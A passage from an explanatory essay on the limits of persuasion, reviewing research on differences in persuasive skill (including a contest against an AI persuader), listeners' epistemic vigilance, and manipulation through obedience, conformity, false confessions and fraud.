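A debater who beat the group's average by 10 points would therefore be predicted to be about 0.3 points better than average. This is the right way to predict any one person's skill, but the predictions vary less than the debaters do. If the true spread among the 43 coached debaters is 0.7, the best of them is probably about 1.5 points above the average, at around 11.2, though the data can't identify who that is.

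The figure of 0.7 is uncertain. Each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, so their results would look much the same whether the true spread was zero or 2 points. The study suggests a wider spread among the tournament winners. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a 0.09% chance that a new persuader from this group would beat the AI's 13.9 points, which implies a spread of about 2.1 points on a bell curve centred on 7.2. If debaters varied as much, one in a thousand would reach nearly 15.

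The tournament leaves it unclear how much people differ in skill. Its winners beat random members of the public by 2.5 points, but each had held only about 13 conversations in the tournament, so luck would have shifted their averages by about 5.5 points. If the true spread among entrants were 0.7 points, the top tenth by score would on average be less than a quarter of a point more skilled than entrants as a whole. So ordinary people differ by more than 0.7 points, or most of the winners' advantage came from practice, advance notice and better pay, or both.

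The evidence is therefore consistent with a between-person spread of 1 or 2 points but not with a spread of 5, which would have been detectable even with this much luck in the results. These estimates also assume that skill follows a bell curve, and a few hundred persuaders are too few to show whether that holds at the extreme end.

### Star performers and sales

Some researchers argue that human performance does not follow a bell curve. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) examined 198 samples containing 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They concluded that performance usually follows a power law, in which most people produce little and a few produce an enormous amount. If persuasive skill followed a power law, the world's best persuader could be far better than anyone in a sample of 275.

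None of the groups that O'Boyle and Aguinis list consists of salespeople, although sales would seem an obvious place to look for exceptional persuaders because results are easy to count. More fundamentally, *Star Performers in Twenty-First Century Organizations* (Aguinis and O'Boyle, 2014) defines a star as someone who contributes a disproportionate share of output, and a salesperson's output depends on more than skill. It also depends on the territory, the product and the customers a predecessor left behind. Managers may also give the best leads to last year's top seller, which turns early luck into a lasting advantage.

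Luck that compounds can produce stars among people of equal ability. Suppose 1,024 equally skilled salespeople start with the same sales, and each year everyone's sales either grow by half or shrink by a quarter, with equal probability. On average, one of them would have ten good years in a row. That person would then sell 32 times as much as a colleague with five good years and five bad ones.

Gaps in sales records can reflect large differences in skill or none at all. To tell which, a company would have to assign leads at random and track its staff over many sales. Without that, star sellers are weak evidence of how much people vary in persuasive skill.

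### Therapists

Therapists also try to change how people think and behave by talking with them, and researchers have measured many therapists' results. They usually report the share of the variation in patients' outcomes that lies between therapists rather than between patients of the same therapist. As with the debaters, this share is the therapist variance divided by the sum of the therapist and patient variances.

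*A systematic review of therapist effects* (Johns, Barkham and colleagues, 2019) found that differences between therapists accounted for an average of 5% of the variation in patients' outcomes across 20 studies, with results from 0.2% to 29%. At 5%, the spread between therapists is √0.05, or about 0.22, of the standard deviation of outcomes. A patient whose therapist is at the 90th percentile can therefore expect to do better than one whose therapist is at the 10th by more than half a standard deviation. For the persuaders, a spread of 0.7 points, compared with variation of about 20 points between conversations, gives a share of only 0.1%. A spread of 2 points would give about 1%.

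The statistical models remove much of the luck, but they don't fully separate therapists' skill from differences in their patients. Of the 20 studies, 17 used records from ordinary clinical practice, where some therapists may see patients who are harder to help. Researchers adjust for measured differences, such as initial symptom severity, but they may miss others.

Most individual therapists are also hard to tell apart. In *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, therapists accounted for 5.8% of the variation. Of 61 therapists, 43 did not differ significantly from average, 8 did significantly better, and 10 did significantly worse. Luck alone would make about three differ significantly, so some of the differences are real, but they involve poor therapists at least as much as outstanding ones.

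Johns and colleagues retell a case from a 1974 study in which two therapists treated disturbed adolescents. Of the 15 treated by one therapist, 4 later developed schizophrenia, compared with 11 of the 13 treated by the other. The adolescents called the more successful therapist "supershrink". But the other therapist became depressed and had little energy for the most disturbed patients, which may explain the difference as much as the first therapist's skill does.

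Some forms of therapy leave more room for individual skill than others. *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* reports a randomised trial in the Netherlands in which 59 therapists delivered one of two treatments. Therapists accounted for 10–16% of the variation in patients' outcomes in a flexible treatment and 2–6% in one that followed a manual. The difference was statistically significant for only one of the outcomes.

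Differences between therapists can almost disappear in written online therapy. *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention for adults* (Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues, 2026) covered more than 4,500 people with symptoms of depression in three trials. All worked through the same course, and a therapist sent written feedback on each part. Patients were assigned to therapists in order of arrival rather than by severity, so no therapist should have had systematically harder cases. Therapists accounted for only 0.2–0.7% of the variation in symptom change. An earlier study of a similar programme had put the share at 7–11% for depression, but it had only ten therapists with about ten patients each, and its estimates were not statistically significant.

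These results suggest caution about the debating contest, which may have found a small spread in skill partly because its format gave unusually talented people little chance to use their talent. Heinrich and colleagues studied therapists who adapted prepared blocks of text, and the course itself accounted for much of the effect. Hackenburg's persuaders wrote their own messages, but they too had to type to a stranger about a fixed topic.

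### Lawyers with randomly assigned cases

A famous trial lawyer may win because of skill or because people with strong cases can afford to hire someone famous. Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, avoided this problem by studying Las Vegas, where the public defender's office assigned felony cases to its lawyers more or less at random. They compared 76 lawyers across 11,866 cases from 2003 to 2005. The lawyers' clients did not differ detectably in age, sex or race, as expected with random assignment.

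Overall, 39% of defendants went to prison or jail, but the rate was 14 percentage points higher for clients of a lawyer at the 10th percentile than for clients of one at the 90th. The gap in sentence length is less clear. Abrams and Yoon give it as 1.2 months in their introduction and 5.8 months in their results. A later version of the paper, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (Abrams and Yoon, 2008), puts it at 5.3 months, about three-quarters of the average sentence.

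The 14-point gap appears to include luck. With about 156 cases each, lawyers of identical ability would have incarceration rates that varied by about 3.9 points, which makes a gap of about 10 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Subtracting the luck as before, by squaring the gaps, gives

√(14² − 10²) ≈ 9.8 points.

This figure is rough because it assumes every lawyer had the same number of cases. The difference would still be large to a defendant, and it can't come from reputation or from picking easy cases.

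It is harder to say how much of this comes from persuasion. Far fewer than 5% of the cases went to trial, so the lawyers mostly negotiated with prosecutors rather than addressing juries. Negotiation involves persuasion, but it also depends on knowing the law, the local judges and the usual outcome for a given charge. Experience seems to have helped with some of this. Lawyers with ten more years in the office obtained sentences about 17% shorter, and their clients were less likely to plead guilty to the original charge. The ranking of a lawyer's law school made no detectable difference.

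### Charisma training

Researchers have also studied persuasive skill by trying to teach it. In *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti trained people to use twelve tactics that researchers associate with charismatic leaders. Nine are verbal, such as metaphors, stories, contrasts and rhetorical questions. The other three are gestures, facial expressions and an animated voice.

In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 34 managers to charisma training or a control group, and asked the managers' co-workers to rate them three months later. In a second, 41 business students gave a speech, took the training and gave the speech again six weeks later, and 135 independent assessors rated the recordings. On average, the training raised ratings of charisma by 0.62 standard deviations, enough to move a typical speaker to about the 73rd percentile.

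Random assignment in the first experiment separates the effect of training from the managers' existing reputations, although the sample of 34 was small. The second experiment had no control group, so the researchers could only adjust statistically for the students' general improvement as speakers. More importantly, neither experiment measured whether anyone changed their mind. The training taught people to display what observers regard as signs of charisma, and observers then rated them as more charismatic and more like leaders. Higher ratings may help someone win a promotion, but a listener can admire a speaker and still disagree.

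A 2026 replication by Klüser and colleagues supports part of the finding. Trained leaders used more of the tactics and followers generally rated them more highly, but the benefits did not appear on every measure. FORRT's *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, an entry in a public record of replication attempts, lists the outcome as mixed.

Antonakis and colleagues also cite a finding that the verbal tactics in candidates' nomination speeches helped predict American presidential elections from 1916 to 2008, even after accounting for the economy. The finding covers only 24 elections and is a correlation. Candidates who expect to win may simply give more stirring speeches.

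### Leaders, con artists and long relationships

The debating contest gives the clearest estimate of how much people differ in persuasion itself, but only for short text conversations between strangers. Persuaders could not use their voice, face or reputation, and they were slowed down because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Some of these limits may matter less than they seem. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which skilled, non-judgmental listening did not increase the effect of a video conversation.

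The length of the relationship may matter more. Johns and colleagues describe work by David Saxon and colleagues in which therapists accounted for 2% of the variation among patients who had two sessions, but 40% among those who had twenty or more. Patients who stay for twenty sessions are unusual, and they may stay longer with therapists they like, so time may not explain the whole difference. But small differences between people could well add up over months. A persuader who knows someone for a year can learn what that person cares about, do them favours and wait for a good moment, none of which is possible in a quarter of an hour.

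Con artists can also choose whom to approach and give up on anyone who seems doubtful, an advantage that the contest removed. Suppose a con artist can fool only one person in 500. After approaching 5,000 people, they would have about ten victims, each of whom might describe them as irresistible, while the other 4,990 would have nothing to report. An experimenter who assigns listeners at random would measure the average effect on all 5,000, which would be close to zero.

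Leaders also work through organisations and loyal followers, which makes their personal contribution hard to isolate. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) partly addressed this problem in a laboratory by repeatedly assigning leaders to new groups at random and measuring how well each group solved problems. If a leader's groups keep doing well with different members, talented followers probably aren't the reason. The better leaders asked more questions and shared the conversation more. But researchers can't randomly assign presidents or founders of religions to countries, and solving a puzzle together is different from winning people over to a cause.

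For figures like these we mostly have biographies, and people write biographies of those who succeeded. If skill accounted for 10% of the variation in success among 10,000 would-be leaders, and circumstances for the rest, the most successful leader would typically be 3.85 standard deviations above average in success but only about √0.1 × 3.85 ≈ 1.2 above average in skill. That leader would be more skilled than almost nine in ten of the others, but about 1,100 would be more skilled still, and hardly anyone would have heard of them.

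## How listeners resist persuasion

However skilled a persuader is, listeners have to notice the message, understand it, believe it and act on it. Most drop out somewhere along the way.

### From hearing a message to acting on it

The psychologist William McGuire described persuasion as a chain in which each step depends on the ones before. *The Development of the Hierarchy of Effects*, a history of such models in advertising, lists the six steps of his 1969 version as presentation, attention, comprehension, yielding, retention and behaviour. *Development action with informed and engaged societies* describes his later version, which has twelve steps.

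A person must pass every step to act, so the share of people who act is the product of the shares who pass each step. The figures below are invented, and each is a share of the people who passed the previous step.

| Step | What has to happen | Ordinary message | Irresistible message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The message reaches the person | 50% | 50% |
| Attention | They notice it | 50% | 50% |
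| Comprehension | They understand it | 80% | 80% |
| Acceptance | They come to agree | 10% | 100% |
| Retention | They still agree when the time comes to act | 50% | 50% |
| Action | They act on it | 50% | 50% |
| All six steps | | 0.5% | 5% |

The ordinary message leads one person in 200 to act. The irresistible message convinces everyone who understands it and leads ten times as many people to act, but 95% still do nothing. A better argument cannot raise the total, because the remaining people drop out at other steps.

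The chain also helps explain why experiments find larger effects than campaigns do. A researcher who pays people to read a message and asks their opinion straight afterwards removes every step except comprehension and acceptance. With the ordinary message, 80% × 10% = 8% of those people would change their minds, sixteen times the share who would act after a campaign. A persuasive chatbot's effect would shrink in the same way if few people chose to talk to it. McGuire advised advertisers and public health agencies for decades, and in *Developing Effective Persuasion Campaigns* (McGuire, 1999) he still described the evidence for the impact of mass media as modest.

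Real persuasion is less orderly than the chain. By the late 1960s, researchers had found that a credible speaker can change people's opinions without making them remember more of the arguments, so a listener may keep the conclusion and forget the reasons. Persuaders can also try more than once, and if each of 20 attempts had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 9.5% of people would eventually act. But the attempts are not independent, since someone who ignored the first message will probably ignore the next.

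### How people check what they hear

Many listeners who understand a message still reject it. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed by others. They compare this vigilance to walking down a busy street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but also keep track of where they are going, mostly without noticing.

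Part of this vigilance is judging whether the speaker knows the subject and has a reason to mislead. Listeners also check the content, because understanding a statement brings related beliefs to mind and they notice any conflict. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Medical training takes years, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest change that restores consistency. If so, a claim that would overturn many of a listener's beliefs will usually damage the speaker's credibility instead. A speaker can get around this by using an argument to show listeners that the claim follows from things they already accept.

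Children show signs of vigilance early. Sperber and colleagues cite experiments in which three-year-olds preferred informants who were kind and had been right before. By age four, children could predict that a dishonest informant would say something false. In a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, most three-year-olds trusted their own eyes over people who kept giving the wrong answer.

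Adults can judge very quickly whether a speaker seems trustworthy. In a 2006 study by Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as people with unlimited time did, with a correlation of 0.73. This correlation does not show whether the judgments were right.

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, went further in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. He argues that people are, if anything, too hard to influence, and that they reject good information, such as evidence that vaccines work, more often than they accept bad information. Attempts at mass persuasion usually fail, as the small effects of election campaigns suggest. He thinks false beliefs often spread because they match people's intuitions, as a flat earth does, rather than because someone was persuasive. He also thinks people profess many of the strangest beliefs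 for social reasons and don't act on them.

This last point is hard to test, because one can explain away almost any absurd belief as something people merely profess. Whether people make serious sacrifices for the belief is better evidence. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* raises another problem. Mercier argues that shoppers can sensibly let an appealing advertisement decide between two nearly identical toothpastes, since the choice hardly matters. The reviewer agrees that this does not make them gullible, but notes that responding to such minor cues also gives manipulators a way to influence them.

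### Would communication survive if listeners were easy to fool?

Sperber and colleagues also give an evolutionary reason to expect vigilance. Listeners benefit from hearing the truth, while speakers benefit from saying whatever has the effect they want. If listeners believed everything, speakers would lie whenever it helped them. Listening would then do more harm than good, and people who ignored others would do better. Since humans communicate constantly, listeners must on average gain from it.

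We can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that believing a true statement is worth 1 unit to a listener, believing a lie costs 3, and 60% of statements are true. Someone who believes everything gets, on average,

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 per statement,

and would be better off not listening. A vigilant listener who rejects 80% of the lies, and mistakenly rejects 10% of the truths, gets

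0.6 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.3.

Communication could also survive because most speakers are honest. If 90% of statements were true, even someone who believed everything would gain 0.6 per statement. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that telling the truth is often easier than keeping up a lie, but argue that speakers are honest partly because listeners are vigilant. Either way, the argument concerns averages, so it implies that speakers did not routinely exploit our ancestors but doesn't rule out an occasional listener losing everything to an exceptional liar.

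Natural selection could only adapt vigilance to the kinds of speakers that existed at the time, so some of a listener's checks may not work on a new kind of persuader, such as a broadcaster or an AI system. Listeners can still compare a claim with their own beliefs, whoever makes it. Judging a speaker's motives is harder when the listener has never met anything like it, can't learn its record and can't hold it to account. Even comparing claims with beliefs can fail when the persuader knows far more than the listener and selects true facts that favour one side. The listener will then find nothing wrong with any single fact, although the overall picture is false.

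On the other hand, people add to their inherited instincts by learning from experience, and they have built institutions such as courts and scientific peer review to check claims that individuals can't. The evolutionary argument is therefore a reason to expect some resistance to any persuader, but we can't use it to estimate how much.

### Strong attitudes, reactance and suspicion

Strongly held attitudes are harder to change. Broockman and Kalla tested this in the 2020 presidential election in *When and why are campaigns' persuasive effects small*. They found that information about Joe Biden changed voters' opinions much more than information about Donald Trump, about whom voters already had firmer views. Voters rated Trump lower on the specific subject of the information, so they had not simply refused to believe it, but their overall opinion of him hardly changed. The two candidates also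 differed in other ways, so attitude strength may not fully explain the result.

People may also resist because they dislike being pushed. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm gave the name "reactance" to the urge to restore a freedom that someone seems to threaten, sometimes by doing the opposite of what they ask. James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders tested the idea in 1976 by putting up signs against graffiti in the men's toilets at a university. Men wrote more on signs that gave a stern order than on polite requests, and more on signs from a senior official than on those from a junior one.

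Listeners also know something about how persuaders work, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright called "persuasion knowledge" in 1994. In experiments that Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani reported in 2000, people thought a shop assistant who flattered a customer was less sincere if the compliment came before the purchase, when the motive was obvious, than if it came afterwards. When the motive was less obvious, people in the customer's position were less suspicious than onlookers, because they also had the shopping to think about. Persuasion knowledge therefore protects people least when they are busy, so a persuader can weaken that protection by giving them other things to think about.

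Suspicion can also protect a false belief. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on transcripts of people arguing with DebunkBot, a chatbot designed to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some who resisted dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one accused it of taking anything written down as the truth. The transcripts can't show whether people resisted because they thought the chatbot was naive or only gave that as an explanation.

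### Are some people immovable?

Many researchers once expected that contrary evidence would often make people more certain of their original view, an effect called backlash. Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that this is rare. Across dozens of policy issues, he finds that facts and arguments move different groups in the same direction by similar amounts, typically about 5 percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation. About a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days. He found no backlash in any of his experiments, and Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood found none when they tested more than fifty corrections of false claims.

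*Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) reports a study of five opinion pieces, including one by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. In an online sample of 860 people, Paul's article raised support for the tax on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. The Republicans moved about twice as far, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Because they had already favoured the tax more than Democrats did, the article widened the gap between the parties.

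These are averages over groups, so they don't show that everyone's views shifted. The experiments suggest that no party or age group as a whole is beyond persuasion, but some individuals may be.

Others may only look immovable. Coppock illustrates this with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. Written in terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false).

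In his example, the claim is that climate change is real and the evidence is a scientific report that the earth is warming. A sceptic gives the claim a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The sceptic thinks scientists would publish the report almost regardless of the facts, with a probability of 99% if the claim is true and 98% if it is false. The report is then only about 1.01 times as likely if the claim is true, so the sceptic's belief rises from 1% to 1.01%, a change no survey could detect. If the same person thought the report ten times as likely if the claim was true, the odds would rise to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. People who seem closed-minded may thus distrust the source, and a persuader who could win the sceptic's trust would have much more effect.

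Coppock's conclusion does not cover messages about which groups support a policy, which are among the most important influences on opinion and can move people in opposite directions. News that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Coppock's book by five political scientists, John Sides points out that such messages are common in real politics, and that survey experiments make people read things they might otherwise avoid. Andrew Little adds that people who reason towards the conclusion they prefer may respond less to evidence without moving against it, so the absence of backlash does not show that they weigh evidence fairly.

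### Where vigilance fails

In the early 1990s, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued that people believe a statement automatically and reject it only with further effort. They showed participants invented definitions, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When a distraction coincided with the signal, participants later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. They cite a 2005 study by Uri Hasson and colleagues in which the statements mattered more, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. So distracted people may be easiest to mislead about things that seem unimportant to them at the time.

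Repetition also makes statements more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate plausible statements, some true and some false, in three sessions two weeks apart. Average belief in the statements that appeared every time rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while belief in new statements stayed about the same. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Knowledge protects people only partly, since in 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition increased belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as that a sari is a Scottish skirt. The effect in the 1977 study was only half a point, but repeating a statement takes no skill and little effort.

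People are also poor at noticing when many sources all rely on one. A hundred people repeating a rumour they heard from the same person provide little more evidence than that person did. Each retelling can also add errors. If each retelling were accurate 95% of the time, a story would survive ten retellings intact only about 60% of the time. Sperber and colleagues think that people notice such problems in face-to-face conversation but often miss them when a belief has spread through a whole society. They conclude that vigilance can't stop false ideas and undeserved reputations from spreading widely.

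Even in person, vigilance does little good when a listener can't check a claim in time. Mercier admits he once gave twenty euros to a respectable-looking man who said he was a doctor, had lost his wallet and urgently needed a taxi. The man gave him a business card with a phone number to call to get the money back. Mercier could have tested the story by calling the number, but he found out it was false only after the man had gone.

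## When manipulation succeeds: pressure, fraud and indoctrination

Mercier lost only twenty euros, but other people have given strangers their life savings, confessed to crimes they did not commit, or obeyed an order to hurt someone who was begging them to stop. The manipulation took anywhere from minutes to years. In many cases we can at least partly separate the effect of the manipulator's words from the effect of the circumstances.

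### Small requests before large ones

Someone who wants a large favour can ask for a small one first, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door technique. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without Pressure*, showed that it works whether the same person or different people make the two requests. In one test, researchers asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" in their front gardens. About 17% agreed when this was the only request, compared with 76% of those who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving.

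The door-in-the-face technique reverses the order, starting with a request that almost everyone refuses and following it with a smaller one. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that 17% of students agreed to take a group of young offenders to the zoo, but 50% agreed if they had just refused to counsel a young offender every week for two years.

Later experiments generally found weaker effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a 1984 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), gives average correlations with compliance of 0.17 for foot-in-the-door and 0.15 for door-in-the-face, even under the best conditions. If about half of people comply, a correlation of 0.17 means a difference of about 17 percentage points in compliance. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* reports a correlation of 0.14 with agreeing to the request, but only 0.08 with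 carrying it out. Foot-in-the-door may be somewhat stronger when the request helps other people. Ferguson (2024) found an effect of 0.44 standard deviations for such requests, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.21.

According to the 1984 analysis, both techniques work only if the request serves a good cause. Foot-in-the-door can also backfire. In *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, Burger (1999) argues that a small first request sets off several reactions at once. People may want to act consistently, which favours agreement, but they may also feel pushed, which favours refusal. These techniques help when the request is already fairly acceptable, but there is little evidence that they would get people to do something they strongly oppose.

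### Milgram's obedience experiments

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran a series of obedience experiments at Yale University. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory test, and to raise the voltage by 15 volts each time. The other man was an accomplice, and the shocks were fake. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used up to four scripted replies, from "Please continue" to a statement that the volunteer had no other choice. In the first version, 26 of 40 men continued to the maximum of 450 volts. *The Obedience Experiments* recounts the decades of argument that Milgram's work set off.

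Milgram then varied the situation. The table shows how many people went all the way in some of the versions.

| Version | Gave the maximum shock |
|---|---|
| Victim in another room | 65% |
| Victim in the same room | 40% |
| Volunteer had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gave orders by telephone | 21% |
| An apparently ordinary man gave the orders | 20% |
| Two other apparent volunteers refused to go on | 10% |
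| Two experimenters gave opposite orders | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 20 to 40 people and could easily be off by 15 points, but chance can't explain the whole range. The man who usually played the experimenter was a biology teacher working from a script. His influence depended on where he stood, what position he seemed to hold and whether anyone contradicted him.

FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* describes a partial replication of Milgram's experiment by Jerry Burger, who stopped the procedure at 150 volts for ethical reasons. In Milgram's comparable version, 33 of 40 people (82.5%) went past that point, and 26 of those went on to the end. In Burger's, 70% were willing to go past it. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 40 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 30 points. Unlike Milgram, Burger found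 that seeing someone else refuse made no difference, though his volunteers saw only one person refuse, while Milgram's saw two.

Researchers disagree about why people continued. Milgram thought they handed responsibility to the person in charge. Reicher, Haslam and Smith, in *Working Toward the Experimenter*, argue instead that people continued because they identified with the experimenter and the goals of his research, and they call this engaged followership. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, restaged several versions with 14 professional actors, who developed characters but did not know what the study would involve. Those who identified more with the experimenter than with the victim gave stronger shocks. Nearly all refused to continue after the fourth scripted reply, the one most like an order, which is hard to explain if people were simply obeying orders.

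Recordings of Milgram's interviews with his volunteers provide some evidence against engaged followership. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz examined 91 of them. Of those who explained why they had continued, fewer than a quarter mentioned the importance of the experiment, and only six people used the word "science" or "scientific". Many said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm. Haslam and Reicher, in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, reply that this trust is a sign that they identified with the experimenter. That seems to stretch the theory, since people can trust a pilot without caring about the airline. Hollander and Turowetz (2018) think several explanations are probably right, each for different people.

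In Milgram's follow-up survey, only 56% of volunteers said they had fully believed the shocks were painful. If many thought nobody would really get hurt, the experiments overstate how readily people knowingly do harm. Either way, some of the volunteers' trust in the experimenter came from the respected institution behind him rather than from anything he said.

### Agreeing with the group

A group can exert similar pressure without anyone giving an order. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after several accomplices had given the same wrong answer aloud. The students repeated that answer in 36.8% of such trials. The average in 44 close replications is 25%.

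*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern. With five accomplices in each group, participants gave the wrong answer 33% of the time. When each correct answer earned them a Swiss franc, the figure fell to 25%. The payment was small, so it isn't clear how often people would conform if they had much more to lose.

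Franzen and Mader then asked five questions about Swiss politics, with the accomplices all saying yes in some groups and all saying no in others. When the accomplices said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when they said the opposite. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader find this strikingly close to the 33% for the lines, but that figure is an effect compared with no pressure, since people almost never misjudge the lines on their own. The 38 points compare pressure in one direction with pressure in the other, so the effect of a single group may be only about half as large.

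It is still a large effect for a few strangers who gave no arguments. Participants also answered aloud, in front of people who had just agreed with one another, and the questions were broad ones they may rarely have thought about. The experiment does not show whether anyone would have voted differently a week later. The group's influence depends on unanimity. Asch found that when one other person gave the right answer, wrong answers fell to about a quarter of their usual level.

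Franzen and Mader found that people who were more open to new experiences conformed less, but found no clear link between conformity and intelligence, self-esteem or the other personality traits they measured. Their personality test had only two questions per trait, so it could have missed modest differences.

### False confessions

Pressure can also make people say something false about themselves. In 1996 Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel asked students to type on a computer and warned them not to touch the ALT key. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter accused them of pressing the key, although none of them had. Of 75 students, 69% signed a confession, and 28% later told someone else they had done it. When the students had to type fast and a supposed witness said she had seen them press the key, all of them signed.

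People can easily believe they pressed a key by accident, and admitting it has few consequences. In 2005, Melissa Russano and colleagues instead accused students of cheating, a more serious offence that some of them had committed. With no special tactics, 46% of the guilty students and 6% of the innocent ones signed a confession. When the interrogator played down the offence and offered a deal, 87% of the guilty and 43% of the innocent signed. The tactics nearly doubled the rate of true confessions and raised the rate of false ones about sevenfold.

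Real suspects face worse consequences, but also far more pressure. In 1989 several teenagers confessed to attacking a jogger in New York's Central Park after hours of questioning. A court overturned the convictions in 2002, after another man confessed and his DNA matched the evidence. In 2004 Steven Drizin and Richard Leo collected 125 proven false confessions from the United States. Where they knew the length of the interrogation, it averaged about 16 hours. In a later survey, American police officers put the usual length at about an hour and a half. Drizin and Leo could count only the cases that came to light, so theirs may not be typical. But many of these suspects could not leave, were exhausted and came to believe that confessing was the quickest way home.

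### Fraud and the search for victims

Fraudsters usually can't lock people in a room, but they can contact large numbers of people and pursue only those who respond. In 2008 computer scientists in California infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and tracked about 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. 28 people tried to buy something, or one for every 12.5 million emails. Spammers can stay in business at such rates because sending email costs them almost nothing.

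Many frauds also need long conversations, which do cost something. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, analyses this problem for emails that promise a share of a fortune in return for a fee. Suppose that a share d of people would eventually pay, that each of them brings a net gain of G, and that each conversation with anyone else wastes an amount C. Talking to everybody is profitable only if

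d × G > (1 − d) × C, or equivalently d > C/(G + C).

If 1% of people would pay, the fraudster profits only if the gain from each victim is more than 99 times the cost of a wasted conversation. Herley suggests that perhaps one person in 10,000 or fewer would fall for this fraud, so the fraudster needs a way to avoid talking to the rest.

He argues that the solution is to send an email that most people find ridiculous. Suppose a believable email gets 10,000 replies, of which 100 lead to payment, while an absurd one gets 500, of which 50 do. If each victim pays $1,000 and each wasted conversation costs $20, the believable email loses $98,000 and the absurd one makes $41,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how a less persuasive message can make more money, because doubters don't reply and the fraudster spends time only on the people most likely to pay.

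Herley's evidence is that 51% of the emails on a website that collects such scams mentioned Nigeria, which many people already associated with fraud. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he has no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may be copying a familiar format, while a few better-written emails make most of the money. Herley's explanation is plausible but untested. His arithmetic does not depend on that explanation, though, and implies that fraud would spread if the conversations became cheaper. If a victim brings in $2,000 and a wasted conversation costs $20, about 1% of people must be willing to pay for the scam to break even. If the conversation costs 20 cents, one in 10,000 is enough.

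Official figures show large losses from fraud but are a poor measure of how often it works. The US Federal Trade Commission received about 2.6 million fraud reports in 2024, with total losses of more than $12.5 billion. Of those who made a report, 38% had lost money, up from 27% a year earlier. The 38% is not a success rate, because most people who ignore a scam don't report it, and many victims don't either.

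A 2019 survey covered about 1,400 people who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. Of these, 47% had not responded to the fraudster, 30% had responded but lost no money, and 23% had lost money. They had all eventually recognised the scam, so they too are an unusual group.

### Vulnerable people and vulnerable moments

Victims' traits probably explain some fraud, though not as much as Herley's talk of finding the most gullible people may suggest. In the 2019 survey, people who lost money tended to know less about finance than those who lost nothing. In the Federal Trade Commission's data, people in their twenties who reported a fraud were more likely to have lost money than people in their seventies. The usual picture of an elderly victim is therefore misleading, although older people typically lost more when they did pay.

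Circumstances can make almost anyone an easier target. Isolated people lack a friend who might say that a story sounds wrong, and victims in the same survey were more often socially isolated. People who are rushed have no time to check, as happened to Mercier. Need makes an offer relevant, so a fake job appeals to someone out of work and a fake romance to someone lonely. Even a cautious person may be isolated, rushed and in need after a divorce or a redundancy.

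Surveys can't fully separate traits from circumstances. People with little money and few friends may also differ in other ways, and losing one's savings can cause isolation. The distinction still matters, because a fraudster can create urgency but can't make a person less knowledgeable. In romance and investment scams, the fraudster may spend weeks becoming the person the victim asks for advice. Researchers have begun to compare language models with human operators in simulations of such relationships.

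### Recruitment to the Unification Church

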